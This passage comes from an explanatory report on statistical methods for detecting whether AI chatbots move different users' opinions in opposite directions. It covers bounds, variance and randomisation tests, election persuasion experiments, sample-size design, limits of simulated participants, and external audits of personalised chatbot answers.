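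The outward push is harder to measure this way. The average effect on the people who would have been in the lowest half could be from a fall of 3.8 points to a rise of 38.8. The data prove that some people moved in each direction, but they only weakly bound the share who did. Kallus's version for scales shows that the chatbot lowered the ratings of between 6% and 94% of users, when the true figure is 50%. The bounds are wide because a 5-point shift is small compared with the spread of opinions, so the ratings in the two groups mostly overlap.

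Kaji and Cao applied their bounds to real experiments on economic policy. In a study of small loans to poor households, the average effect on the value of livestock was not statistically significant, partly because values varied so much among richer households. But the bounds showed a significant gain among households that would otherwise have owned little. In a study of a Connecticut welfare reform, the bounds showed that the reform led some people to work more and others to work less.

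### Testing whether effects are unequal

The bounds treat the SDs and percentages as exact, but two random samples differ a little by chance. A test for unequal effects checks whether the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The simplest test compares the standard deviations of the two groups. In *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection*, Boileau, Zaki and colleagues (2025) developed a version that uses machine learning and works in experiments and observational studies. Its main advantage is that it can detect unequal effects even if nobody measured the moderator. The researchers wanted such a test for trials of cooling comatose patients after cardiac arrest. Two large trials found no significant average difference between target temperatures, but some doctors suspect that the best temperature depends on details that are hard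 to record in an emergency, such as how long the brain went without enough blood.

Equal SDs don't prove equal effects. Boileau and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect exact cancellation to be uncommon. It may be more common in persuasion, because a slight inward pull is enough to offset the extra variance from pushes in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot pulled people inward. A difference in SDs also doesn't prove that opinions changed. If talking about an issue makes people answer more carefully, their answers will contain less random error and the SD may fall.

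Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, describe a test that can compare the whole distribution of outcomes. For a chatbot experiment, it works like this:

1. Assume that the chatbot moved everyone by the same amount, such as 0 points. The researcher can then fill in each person's missing outcome.
2. Remove the assumed effect from the chatbot group's ratings. For every point on the scale, compare the share of people in each group who are at or below it, and record the largest gap.
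3. Reassign people to the two groups at random thousands of times, using the filled-in outcomes, and record the largest gap each time.
4. Calculate how often these random gaps are at least as large as the real one. This is the P value.

The researcher doesn't know the true average effect, so the test repeats these steps for every value in a confidence interval and keeps the largest P value. It then adds a small amount to that P value to allow for the chance that the interval misses the true average. This limits the rate of false alarms even in small samples, but makes the test less sensitive. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) adapts the approach to use machine learning.

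In the example of 1,000 users, the largest gap between the distributions would be about 6 percentage points for the outward push, 5 for the inward pull and 0.7 for birth dates. Comparing whole distributions can catch changes that leave the SD alone, but it does little to reveal an influence unrelated to prior opinion, and it can't detect an influence that leaves the distribution unchanged. Ding and colleagues find it hard to imagine large effects that vary between people and still leave the distribution unchanged in practice, but this could easily happen in a yes-or-no vote if equal numbers switched each way.

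Whether effects are equal can also depend on the scale. A training programme that raises everyone's earnings by the same amount gives the poorest workers the largest percentage gain. Ding and colleagues prove that if one group's outcomes are higher across the whole distribution, some rescaling would make the effect look constant, so a critic could attribute unequal effects to the choice of scale. The choice of scale can't explain them if the average effect is exactly zero and the distributions differ, because the distributions must then cross. One group is higher in some parts of the distribution and lower in others, and stretching the scale can't turn that into a constant shift.

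A significant result shows that effects vary, but not why. Ding and colleagues applied their test to a large randomised study of Head Start, the US federal preschool programme. Substantial variation in effects remained even after they allowed effects to differ by children's age, language background and earlier academic skills.

Other randomisation tests estimate how many people gained or lost. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) set out an early version, which compares people's ranks. To test whether at most 10% of the treated group gained, the researcher finds the pattern of effects that best fits the data while letting at most 10% gain. If even that pattern fits poorly, the researcher concludes that more than 10% gained. The researcher can test how many lost by reversing the sign of each outcome.

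A rank-based randomization test could prove that a chatbot moved some people up and others down without using any personal characteristics, but its result depends heavily on how it weights different ranks. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) combine several sets of weights in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, so that researchers don't have to guess the best one in advance. In an experiment on teacher training, their combined test suggested that roughly half of the trained teachers benefited, while a test with a single set of weights could suggest that only a small minority did. The second number was lower because that test failed to detect the other teachers' gains.

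### Finding who moved in each direction

If researchers suspect that a characteristic moderates the effect, the most direct way to detect opposite effects is to split people by that characteristic and estimate the average effect in each group. This works only if they choose the right characteristic.

Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016), in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, separate the variation in effects that people's recorded characteristics explain from the variation that remains. Newer tests use machine learning to look for the explained part, so researchers don't have to pick a single characteristic to test. Yu (2026), in *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, tests whether average effects differ between people with different recorded characteristics. The test compares the errors from predicting the same effect for everyone with the errors from predicting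 effects from people's characteristics. If using the characteristics makes the predictions reliably better, the effects vary with them. Yu found variation in the effects of a job training programme that older tests had missed.

*A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2026) presents a test that lets researchers include many characteristics in the analysis but check whether effects vary with a smaller set that matters for policy. Neither test can detect variation unrelated to the characteristics it examines, so it can be useful to compare SDs as well. Boileau and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured moderator may be responsible if the SDs differ but the average effect seems the same for every kind of person.

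A causal forest estimates which people have larger or smaller effects. It builds many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits people by characteristics such as age or party to find groups that the treatment affects differently. It then combines the trees to predict the effect for someone with a given set of characteristics. Researchers can use it to find moderators that nobody had thought of, including combinations such as being older and rarely using AI.

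Searching through many characteristics also produces false discoveries. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests on characteristics that have no influence, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Boileau and colleagues cite evidence that methods for finding moderators among many characteristics can report too many false ones and miss too many real ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a few moderators in advance, or by searching in one part of the data and checking the results in another.

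### Searching for moderators in election experiments

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Between 1,530 and 2,306 people in each country talked to an AI model that argued for one of two leading candidates, chosen at random. They rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

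In the US, people who heard the AI's case for one candidate ended up 2.9 points apart from those who heard its case for the other. In Canada and Poland, the gap was about 10 points when the model could use facts and evidence. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign might differ.

The experiment randomly assigned which candidate the model argued for, and the two groups moved in opposite directions, which a combined average would hide. In Canada, people moved 4.6 points toward Mark Carney when the model argued for him and 5.2 points toward Pierre Poilievre when it argued for his side. If the groups were equal in size, the average change would be 0.3 points toward Poilievre.

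The researchers then used causal forests to look for characteristics that predicted larger effects. They trained each forest on part of the data and estimated the effects on the rest. The Canadian search covered 19 characteristics, including age, religion, feelings about political parties and use of AI. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor, and people who trusted it more moved further. In Poland, age was the strongest predictor, and older people moved less.

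These searches were exploratory, so their results are better treated as hypotheses than as proof, though the Canadian result agrees with Costello and colleagues' finding that people who trusted AI more moved further toward whichever side they heard. Lin and colleagues' forests also compared two persuasive models with each other and did not include a control group that had no conversation. This was therefore a search for people who responded more strongly to the choice of model, not for people whom the same model moved in opposite directions.

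A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics did compare persuasion with a control group. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points toward the measure and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. Supporters outnumbered opponents 209 to 99, so the average effect across all of them was only about +1 point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.6 to +4.6.

The gap between the two groups' effects was 20.4 points, more than four times its standard error. This is strong evidence of opposite effects, and it doesn't depend on an algorithm to find the groups, because the researchers planned the split in advance. Even if everyone within each group had moved by the same amount, the standard deviation of individual effects would have been about 9.5 points, ignoring sampling error.

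The supplement to the election experiments also contains patterns that look like opposite effects but may not be. In Canada, Carney supporters rated their likelihood of voting before and after talking to the pro-Carney model. The average rose by 5.4 points among those who started below 100% and fell by 1.2 points among those who started at 100%. People at 100% can only stay there or go down, so inconsistent answers alone would produce a fall. Lin and colleagues give this explanation for a similar pattern in Poland.

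A ceiling on the scale can also create a false moderator in a randomised comparison. In the US, among Trump supporters whose stated likelihood of voting started below 100%, the pro-Trump model raised it by 4.0 points compared with the pro-Harris model. Among those already at 100%, the difference was 0.8 points. The second group may have been just as receptive to the message but had no room to report an increase.

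Lin and colleagues report q-values as well as P values to account for the many comparisons. A referee had asked for such a correction in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The 1.2-point fall among Carney supporters had a P value of 0.023, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but its q-value was 0.121, which means that an estimated 12% of results at least that strong are false discoveries.

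Another referee wanted to know how many people had switched candidates, because a change from 100 to 98 may not mean much. Counting people who cross the midpoint would help answer this, but it would also include people near the middle who answered inconsistently. Comparing how many cross in each randomly assigned group is more informative, although it still gives only the net difference.

One result from Poland is harder to dismiss. When the researchers told a model to support Karol Nawrocki without using facts, his average rating rose by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. Among his own supporters, it fell by 3.3 points (P = 0.008, q = 0.003). Lin and colleagues conclude that the conversation pushed these supporters toward his opponent. But this was a change over time in a group that started toward one end of the scale, so some of the fall could again come from inconsistent answers.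 The q-value accounts for chance findings but not for this ceiling effect. Comparing these supporters with similar ones who had no conversation would provide better evidence.

### Measuring movement in any direction

All of these tests look for differences between people's effects. A regulator might instead want to know how far a company can move people, whichever way they go. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this for digital platforms:

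performative power = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a user's opinion or behaviour as things stand, z_f(u) is what it would be if the company took action f, and dist is the distance between them. E is the mean over any randomness in the outcomes. On an opinion scale, the distance can be the number of points between two ratings. Moving one person up 5 points and another down 5 then gives an average distance of 5, even though the average effect is zero. All three influences in the 1,000-user example have an average distance of 5 points.

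Hardt and colleagues developed the measure, performative power, for competition policy. One of their examples is how much a video platform could change the time people spend watching radical content by changing its recommendations. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning what people already want from steering them toward something else. A company with little performative power can gain little by steering.

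Personalisation tends to increase this power. In Hardt and colleagues' economic model, a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each user, and competition between two identical services can reduce that power to zero. A chatbot company that can choose a different argument for each user can still give everyone the same one, so its maximum power is at least as large as that of a company limited to a single argument, and may be much larger.

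Researchers can usually only put bounds on performative power. They can't test every action available to a company, so an experiment on one version of a chatbot gives at most a lower bound on what the company could do. Even for that version, they can only bound the average distance, because it depends on both outcomes for each person and they observe only one.

The size of the average effect is a lower bound on how far people moved on average, because movements in opposite directions cancel out. When the average effect is zero, this bound is also zero, so it can't show that anyone moved. A better bound comes from sorting the ratings in each group and pairing the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The average size of the gap within each pair is the smallest average movement that could have produced the two sets of ratings.

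| Influence | True average distance | Lower bound from ratings alone | Lower bound when prior camp is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points outward | 5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 points inward | 5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 points up or down by birth date | 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

These figures again assume that ratings in each camp follow a bell curve, and they ignore sampling error. Kaji and Cao credit Tetenov with earlier work on bounds for absolute effects, which count movement in either direction as positive. The upper bounds are much less useful. For the outward push, the average distance could reach 38.8 points if the people with the lowest ratings without the chatbot would have the highest ratings with it.

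Asking people for a rating before and after a conversation shows how far each person's rating moved, but that distance includes random variation in their answers (the noise floor). This variation doesn't cancel out in the average when increases and decreases both count as positive. If each answer varies randomly around a person's true opinion with an SD of 5 points, two answers will differ by 5.6 points on average even when the opinion hasn't changed.

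## How should a study be designed to catch opposite effects?

A study is most likely to catch opposite effects if, before anyone talks to the chatbot, researchers record the characteristics that might determine which way each person moves. In the example of 1,000 users, researchers who know the right characteristic need about 140 people in each group to detect pushes of 5 points up and down. If they don't know it, they may need thousands. Either way, they need a control group, because people's answers change even when nobody has influenced them.

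### Why the average size of change misleads

The average size of people's rating changes, ignoring direction, includes random variation. If people's changes between two surveys are normally distributed around zero with an SD of 10 points when nothing influences them, the mean absolute change is still 10 × √(2/π), or about 8.0 points.

If a chatbot pushes half the users up 5 points and the other half down 5, the mean absolute change rises only to about 9.0:

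mean absolute change = σ√(2/π) × e^(−μ²/2σ²) + μ[1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)] = 7.04 + 1.91 ≈ 9.0

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random changes, μ is the size of the push, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Reporting that the chatbot moved opinions by 9 points would be badly wrong, since 8 of those points would have appeared without it. Subtracting the control group's 8.0 points leaves 1 point instead of the true push of 5, because many people's random changes run opposite to their push and the two partly cancel.

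Variances are easier to interpret, because they add up when the pushes are unrelated to the random changes. The variance of the changes is 100 in the control group and 100 + 25 = 125 in the chatbot group, so

SD of individual effects = √(variance of changes with the chatbot − variance of changes in the control group) = √25 = 5

*A Statistical Framework to Interpret Individual Response to Intervention* gives this formula for nutrition and exercise research. The variance in the control group estimates the noise, and any additional variance in the treatment group estimates how much individual effects differ.

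According to *Within-individual design for assessing true individual responses in resistance training-induced muscle hypertrophy*, the method assumes that the control group's changes reflect only random error and that this error is about the same size in both groups. A conversation that makes people answer more carefully breaks the second assumption. If the SD of their random changes fell from 10 to 8.7, the variance with the chatbot would be about 75 from random changes plus 25 from the pushes, or 100. That equals the control group's variance, so the comparison would miss the pushes. In their review of nutrition trials, *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, Takeda and Sawabe (2026) accept extra variance only as screening evidence, partly because people dropping out of one group can also produce it.

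The noise floor also limits what researchers can say about any one person. Norbury and Seymour (2018), in *Response heterogeneity*, describe a proposal to put a margin of 1.96 control-group SDs around each patient's change. In the example, that margin is almost 20 points either way. About 5% of users would change by more than that without any influence, compared with 8% of users whom the chatbot had pushed by 5 points. Most of the users who changed by more than the margin would therefore have done so without the chatbot.

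### When random error looks like an inward pull

Random error can also look like opposite effects. Someone who gives an extreme answer probably holds a strong view, but may also have answered a little more extremely than usual that day. Very high answers therefore tend to fall the next time and very low ones tend to rise, which is called regression to the mean.

In the example, changes with an SD of 10 imply that random error makes up 50 of the 225 points of variance within each camp. On average, people's second answers therefore move 22% of the way back toward their camp's mean. A member of the upper camp who first answers 87.5 drops by 5 points, and a member of the lower camp who first answers 12.5 rises by 5. Without a control group, a researcher could think the chatbot had moderated these users' opinions. The drift would also hide a real outward push of 5 points among them.

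With random assignment, regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so comparing people across the groups who gave similar first answers removes it. Norbury and Seymour also warn against correlating people's changes with their starting scores. The change is calculated from the starting score, so an error that makes the score too high makes the change too low. To avoid this, researchers can ask the question twice before the conversation, using one answer to sort people into camps and the other as the starting score.

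### Before the conversation

The study begins with a survey, ideally some days before the conversation, so that people are less likely to remember their exact answers. The survey should cover views on each issue and characteristics that might moderate the chatbot's effect, such as prior opinion and party. It should also measure trust in AI, which predicted how far people moved in both Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments and the Canadian election experiment. If people use their own chatbot accounts, the survey should also record whether the chatbot has access to earlier conversations.

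Some researchers worry that asking for an opinion first will make people stick to it later, so it is worth leaving out the first survey for a random subset of participants. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, compared designs with and without repeated questions in six studies and found that repeating the questions made estimates much more precise and caused little or no bias. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* reports a partial replication with 13,163 American adults and also favors repeating the questions in most survey experiments. But these studies tested average effects. An urge to be consistent could still shrink movements in both directions without biasing an average that is already zero.

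Asking several questions about each issue and averaging the answers reduces random error. If the errors are independent, using four questions reduces the standard deviation of the random changes from 10 to 5. Before the conversations start, the researchers should also write down which way they expect each person to move, so that the sides for the signed effect are fixed in advance.

The study should cover several issues, because a chatbot may push people apart on one issue and together on another. Adding participants can't make up for having too few issues. If the true effect varies between issues with an SD of 3 points, an average over four issues estimates the effect for issues in general with a standard error of at least 1.5 points, however many people take part. With 30 issues, the error due to variation between issues falls to about 0.5 points.

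### Which conversations to compare

The researchers then randomly assign people within each camp, so that each camp is split evenly between the groups. The control group should have a placebo conversation, a chat of similar length with the same chatbot about an unrelated topic. Comparing the groups separates the effect of what the chatbot says about the issue from the effects of spending ten minutes typing, getting tired or becoming more comfortable with AI. The placebo conversation doesn't get people thinking about the issue, so the study needs another group that writes about the issue without a chatbot to account for that effect.

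A placebo conversation also helps when many people never start the chat. If only half of those invited start, comparing everyone invited halves the apparent effect, so the study needs four times as many people as it would if everyone started. If both groups get the same invitation and learn the subject only after starting, researchers can compare just the people who started and need to invite only twice as many.

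Researchers can isolate the effect of tailoring by giving some participants a chatbot that uses another participant's profile, as in the wrongly tailored messages that Hackenburg and Margetts tested. The model, the instructions and the amount of personal detail stay the same, and only the match between profile and user changes. If the study fixes which side the chatbot argues, the swap tests whether a matching profile makes the argument stronger. If the chatbot can choose its side, the swap also tests whether the profile determines which side each person hears.

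Suppose that a chatbot agrees with whatever view the profile suggests, and that this moves each of the 1,000 users 5 points toward the side they hear:

| Conversation | Overall mean | Gap between camps | True average distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Chatbot with the user's own profile | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Chatbot with a random participant's profile | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Chatbot with a profile from the other camp | 50 | 20 | 5 |

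A random profile comes from the user's own camp half the time, so the pushes that widen the gap between camps and those that narrow it cancel out. The chatbot still moves people as far as it does with the right profile, but the movement no longer depends on their prior views. The 10-point difference in the gap is therefore the effect of tailoring on divergence. Using profiles from the other camp doubles the difference, but it compares tailoring with deliberate mismatching. The study should also include a chatbot without a profile, since a wrong profile can do worse than no profile.

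The swap works less well in a long conversation, because users may reveal their real views and the chatbot may adapt to them. The comparison then measures only what the profile adds to what users reveal. Researchers should save the transcripts and have raters record which side the chatbot argued, without telling them which profile it had.

### How many people the study needs

The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The calculations here also assume a 5% risk of a false alarm, two groups of equal size and two camps of equal size. The power and false-alarm targets contribute a factor of (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, to the required sample size.

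If the chatbot moves everyone up 5 points, and the researchers adjust for prior camp so that the remaining SD is 15, each group needs

n = 2 × 15² × 7.85 / 5² ≈ 141 people

If it moves the upper camp up 5 points and the lower camp down 5, the researchers compare the effects in the two camps, which differ by 10 points:

n = 8 × 15² × 7.85 / 10² ≈ 141 people

The numerator is four times as large because each camp contains only half the people and the comparison involves two effects, each with its own error. But the gap is twice as large as the uniform effect, which divides the required sample by four, so the two changes cancel out. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual rule that detecting a difference between subgroups takes about four times the sample needed to detect an overall effect of the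 same size. That rule applies here if the gap is only 5 points, for example because one camp moves 5 points and the other doesn't move. Each group then needs about 565 people.

A gap between the camps' effects doesn't prove that they moved in opposite directions, so the study should test the effect in each camp separately. Each group needs about 370 people for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect in both camps.

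When the moderator is unknown, as with birth dates, the researchers have to compare variances. Cai and Wang (2022), in *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing, and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)*, describe a test that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, uses in its product experiments. It compares the logarithms of the two variances and implies a sample size of roughly

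n = 7.85 × 2(κ − 1) / [ln(V_t / V_c)]²

where V_t and V_c are the variances in the treatment and control groups. Kurtosis, written κ, measures how much of the variance comes from extreme values. It is 3 for a bell curve and 2.5 for the example's two overlapping camps. The final variances are 475 and 450, so each group needs about 8,000 people. A researcher who wrongly assumed a single bell curve would plan for 10,700.

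Comparing before-and-after changes removes the large, stable differences between people. The variances being compared are then 125 and 100, and the required sample size falls to about 630.

| What the researchers know and measure | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Moderator known, final ratings adjusted for camp | 140 |
| Moderator known, clear effect required in each camp | 370 |
| Moderator unknown, final ratings | 8,000 |
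| Moderator unknown, final ratings compared within camps | 2,800 |
| Moderator unknown, changes with a noise SD of 10 | 630 |
| Moderator unknown, changes with a noise SD of 5 | 65 |

The last row shows the benefit of averaging four questions if their errors are independent and the chatbot moves all four answers equally. In practice, questions on the same issue tend to share some error, so the benefit would be smaller. When the moderator is known, before-and-after ratings also cut the requirement from about 140 to about 63.

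Smaller pushes are much harder to detect when the moderator is unknown. If the chatbot moves people 2.5 points instead of 5, the sample needed with a known moderator rises fourfold, from 140 to 565. With an unknown moderator and a noise SD of 10, comparing changes takes about 8,500 people per group instead of 630, because halving the pushes cuts the extra variance to a quarter.

Mills and colleagues give an example from a trial that randomly assigned 297 people with depression to online therapy or a waiting list, 210 of whom completed the survey four months later. The standard deviation (SD) of depression scores was 11.2 in the therapy group and 13.5 in the waiting-list group, but most tests of this difference gave P values between 0.05 and 0.07. Adjusting for initial depression shrank the difference in SD, as one would expect if therapy helped the most depressed people most.

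Mills and colleagues pooled 11 trials of computer-based treatment and found that the variance with treatment was 0.82 times the variance without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.00. Persuasion researchers could pool their results in the same way if every study published the standard deviation of changes in each group.

### After the conversation

Researchers should measure opinions immediately after the conversation and again weeks later, without another conversation in between, because opposite effects may fade at different speeds. If the upward effect lasts and the downward one disappears, an average effect that was zero on the first day becomes positive a month later.

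People also drop out between surveys. If opponents of a policy dislike the conversation and leave, the remaining group will look more favourable and less divided. To check for this in the depression trial, Mills and colleagues compared the variance of initial scores among the people who stayed in each group, and found no difference.

If the expected moderators don't explain the results, the researchers can search for others. They should first split participants at random into two halves and set one aside. In the other half, they can use any method, such as a causal forest, to find a rule that predicts from earlier answers whether a person will move up or down. They then apply the rule once to the half they set aside, counting movement in the predicted direction as positive. Random patterns from the search won't carry over to this half, so a positive effect on this measure is evidence of opposite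 movement, unless everyone moves the same way and the rule only separates those who move more from those who move less. To rule that out, the researchers should check that the effects in the two predicted groups have opposite signs on the original scale.

The confirmation half has to be large enough to detect an effect even when the rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction. If every user moves 5 points and the rule predicts the direction correctly for 80% of them, the average effect in the predicted direction is 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 points. Detecting it takes about 390 people per group in the confirmation half alone. If the rule is right for only 60%, the average effect falls to 1 point, and detecting it takes about 3,500 people per group.

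Takeda and Sawabe warn against the common shortcut of treating a significant effect among opponents but not among supporters as evidence that the two effects differ. The supporter group may be smaller or more variable, so researchers have to test the difference between the effects directly.

As a useful check in Snap's procedure, Cai and Wang ran their test on data from before each experiment started, when any difference between the groups had to be random, and confirmed that it didn't raise too many false alarms. During real experiments, the test more often flagged measures with a ceiling, such as the number of days a person used the app. In one advertising experiment, the best characteristic they found explained at most about 19% of the variation in effects, so even a successful search can leave most of the variation unexplained.

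### Giving each person both conditions

In a crossover trial, each person gets the treatment and the control at different times, in random order. This seems to come close to observing both outcomes for the same person. But the two answers still contain random error, so one period of each can't show whether a person's apparent effect would happen again.

Repeating both conditions solves this problem. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* explains that a set of trials in which each patient alternates between treatments can separate real differences between patients from other variation. In the chatbot example, each person would have two treatment periods and two control periods, giving two separate estimates of the effect on them. If the estimates differ between people only because of random error, the two estimates won't be correlated across people. If each person's true effect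 is consistently 5 points up or down, the correlation is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. Detecting this correlation takes about 195 people in total, compared with about 1,260 in the two-group study of changes, and doesn't require knowing the moderator.

The calculation assumes that each effect disappears before the next period begins. Norbury and Seymour doubt that this holds for psychological therapies, and it is a poor assumption for persuasion. Suppose the chatbot permanently raises everyone's opinion by 5 points. People who had the control first will show an effect of 5, but people who heard the chatbot first will still be persuaded during the control period, so they will give the same answer both times and show no effect. The effect will then seem to vary between people even though it is the same for everyone.

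Longer gaps between periods leave less of the earlier effect, but it fades slowly. In Velez and colleagues' test on social media attitudes, about 60% of the initial effect remained after three weeks and 18% after nine. With nine-week gaps, the four periods would take about half a year. Measuring a 5-point effect on a single person with a standard error of 2.5 points would require 16 periods of each kind, which would take more than five years with the same gaps. The person would also have heard the arguments before, so later conversations might not have the same effect.

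A more practical version assigns the conditions to different issues, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with their tasks. One participant might discuss housing with the chatbot and have a placebo conversation before answering questions on immigration, while another does the reverse. Persuasion on one issue is less likely to affect views on an unrelated one. With enough issues per person, this design can show whether a chatbot repeatedly pushes the same people toward their initial views, but it can't show what a particular person would have thought about housing without the chatbot.

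### Can simulated participants replace people?

Researchers can prompt a language model to answer as a person with a given age, job and set of opinions. Simulated participants are cheap, and they seem to remove the main obstacle to measuring individual effects, because the same simulated person can do the experiment once with the chatbot and once without.

However, the simulated person may change with the conversation, a problem that Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The description leaves most of the man's life open, so the model fills the gaps with whatever fits the conversation. It may play a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. The two men's answers could then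 differ because one is an athlete and the other is not.

To detect drift, Lin, Yun and colleagues asked simulated users about traits that a conversation shouldn't change, such as race, citizenship and political party. They used the total variation distance to measure how much the answers differed between the two conditions. This is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share giving each answer. If a simulated user claims to be a Democrat in 60% of runs after one message and 40% after another, and a Republican otherwise, the distance is 0.2. The tests covered opinion surveys with a leading statement before the question, conversations in which a chatbot praised or criticised a book, and similar conversations about a film. Drift appeared in all three settings, although two of the smaller models showed very little in the film conversations.

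Drift is especially damaging in a study of polarisation. Suppose a chatbot argues for a policy and persuades nobody, but 20% of the simulated users in the lower camp drift into the upper camp, which is 30 points higher. The original lower camp's average still rises by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, more than the 5-point push in the example.

Adding more detail to each description often reduced the drift, but in several models, specifying region, income, education and marital status increased it at first. Adding answers to questions closely related to the experiment helped more. For GPT-OSS-20B, the added details made little difference in the book and film conversations.

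Simulated participants can greatly overstate how much persuasion changes real people's intentions. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) ran the same experiment on environmental behaviour with three sets of about 1,200 participants: real Americans, models simulating those same people, and models simulating invented people. On a scale from 0 to 1, intentions to act rose by 0.007 among the real people, 0.107 among their simulated counterparts and 0.187 among the invented people.

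The participants also reported how much single-use plastic they had already used, which a short chat can't change. After a chat without personalisation, real people's answers stayed almost the same, while the simulated counterparts' scores fell by 0.21 and the invented people's by 0.17. Doudkin and colleagues suspect a bias toward socially desirable answers. User drift could also produce this pattern if the models were simulating different people after the chat.

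Newer models can get the average right and still misrepresent individuals. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six models simulate each person (*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*). When given people's real initial views, five of the six models showed no clear bias in the average final view. GPT-5-Mini's typical error for an individual was 0.82 points on a 5-point scale, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so its average was off by only 0.01 points.

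The simulated people also changed their views more often than real people, but by smaller amounts that varied less. A simulation that replaces a few large shifts with many small ones would hide a chatbot's influence on a susceptible minority. When the models had to generate the initial views, they failed to reproduce the final ones, even when given demographic and personality details.

Models can understate or overstate how much people's attitudes vary. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had about a quarter of the real variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 1.64 times the real variance on whether vaccines are safe, but only 0.70 times on confidence in federal oversight. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated data by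 stretching every distribution by the same factor.

Realistic simulated answers don't guarantee accurate effect estimates either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three small, older language models to simulate an experiment that had tested climate messages on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regression did, but their estimates of the average effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the regression's error. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

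To find opposite effects, a simulation has to get the moderators right, and the evidence that models can do this is also discouraging. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in a survey experiment, but the moderators differed from one model to another. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), even the direction of the effect depended on how the listener was simulated. The same unsophisticated persuader raised belief by 0.076 in an ordinary simulated listener and lowered it by 0.069 in one with a structured model of its beliefs.

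Simulations are still useful for rehearsing a study, for example to find confusing questions or faulty analysis code. They can also make estimates more precise if real people take part. Hullman and Broska (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, favour statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to estimate and correct the simulation's errors. Under explicit assumptions, this can give valid estimates at a lower cost than a study with people alone. To detect opposite effects, researchers would have to calibrate each camp separately. If a simulation overstates the upward push in one camp and the downward push in the other, and these errors cancel in the overall average, calibrating on that average would leave both errors in place.

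## How can outsiders check what a chatbot tells different people?

Researchers outside a company can ask its chatbot the same question with different user profiles and compare the answers. In one respect, this is easier than measuring persuasion. Researchers can't observe how the same person would turn out both with and without a conversation, but they can see how a chatbot answers both with and without a user's profile. Because chatbots rarely give the same answer twice, researchers also have to repeat the question under the same conditions to measure how much the answers vary by chance. These repeats serve the same purpose as a control group in a survey of people.

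Audits differ mainly in where the users come from. An auditor can describe an invented user in the prompt, give a new account a scripted history, or recruit volunteers to send test questions through their own accounts.

| Kind of audit | What it controls | What it misses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented profile | Everything except the description of the user | The consumer chatbot's own instructions and memory, and the ways real users reveal who they are | An application programming interface (API), which lets software query the model directly |
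| Scripted account | Everything in the account's history | Whether real histories resemble the script | Accounts on the consumer chatbot, and time to build up their histories |
| Volunteer's account | The question, and whether memory is on | Which part of the user's history changed the answer | Volunteers who will share answers, and a memory setting they can switch off |

### Asking thousands of questions as invented users

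The easiest way for outsiders to ask a chatbot many questions as different people is to invent user profiles. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich (2023) told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation, then asked it factual questions about public figures and organisations. The answers differed depending on the affiliation.

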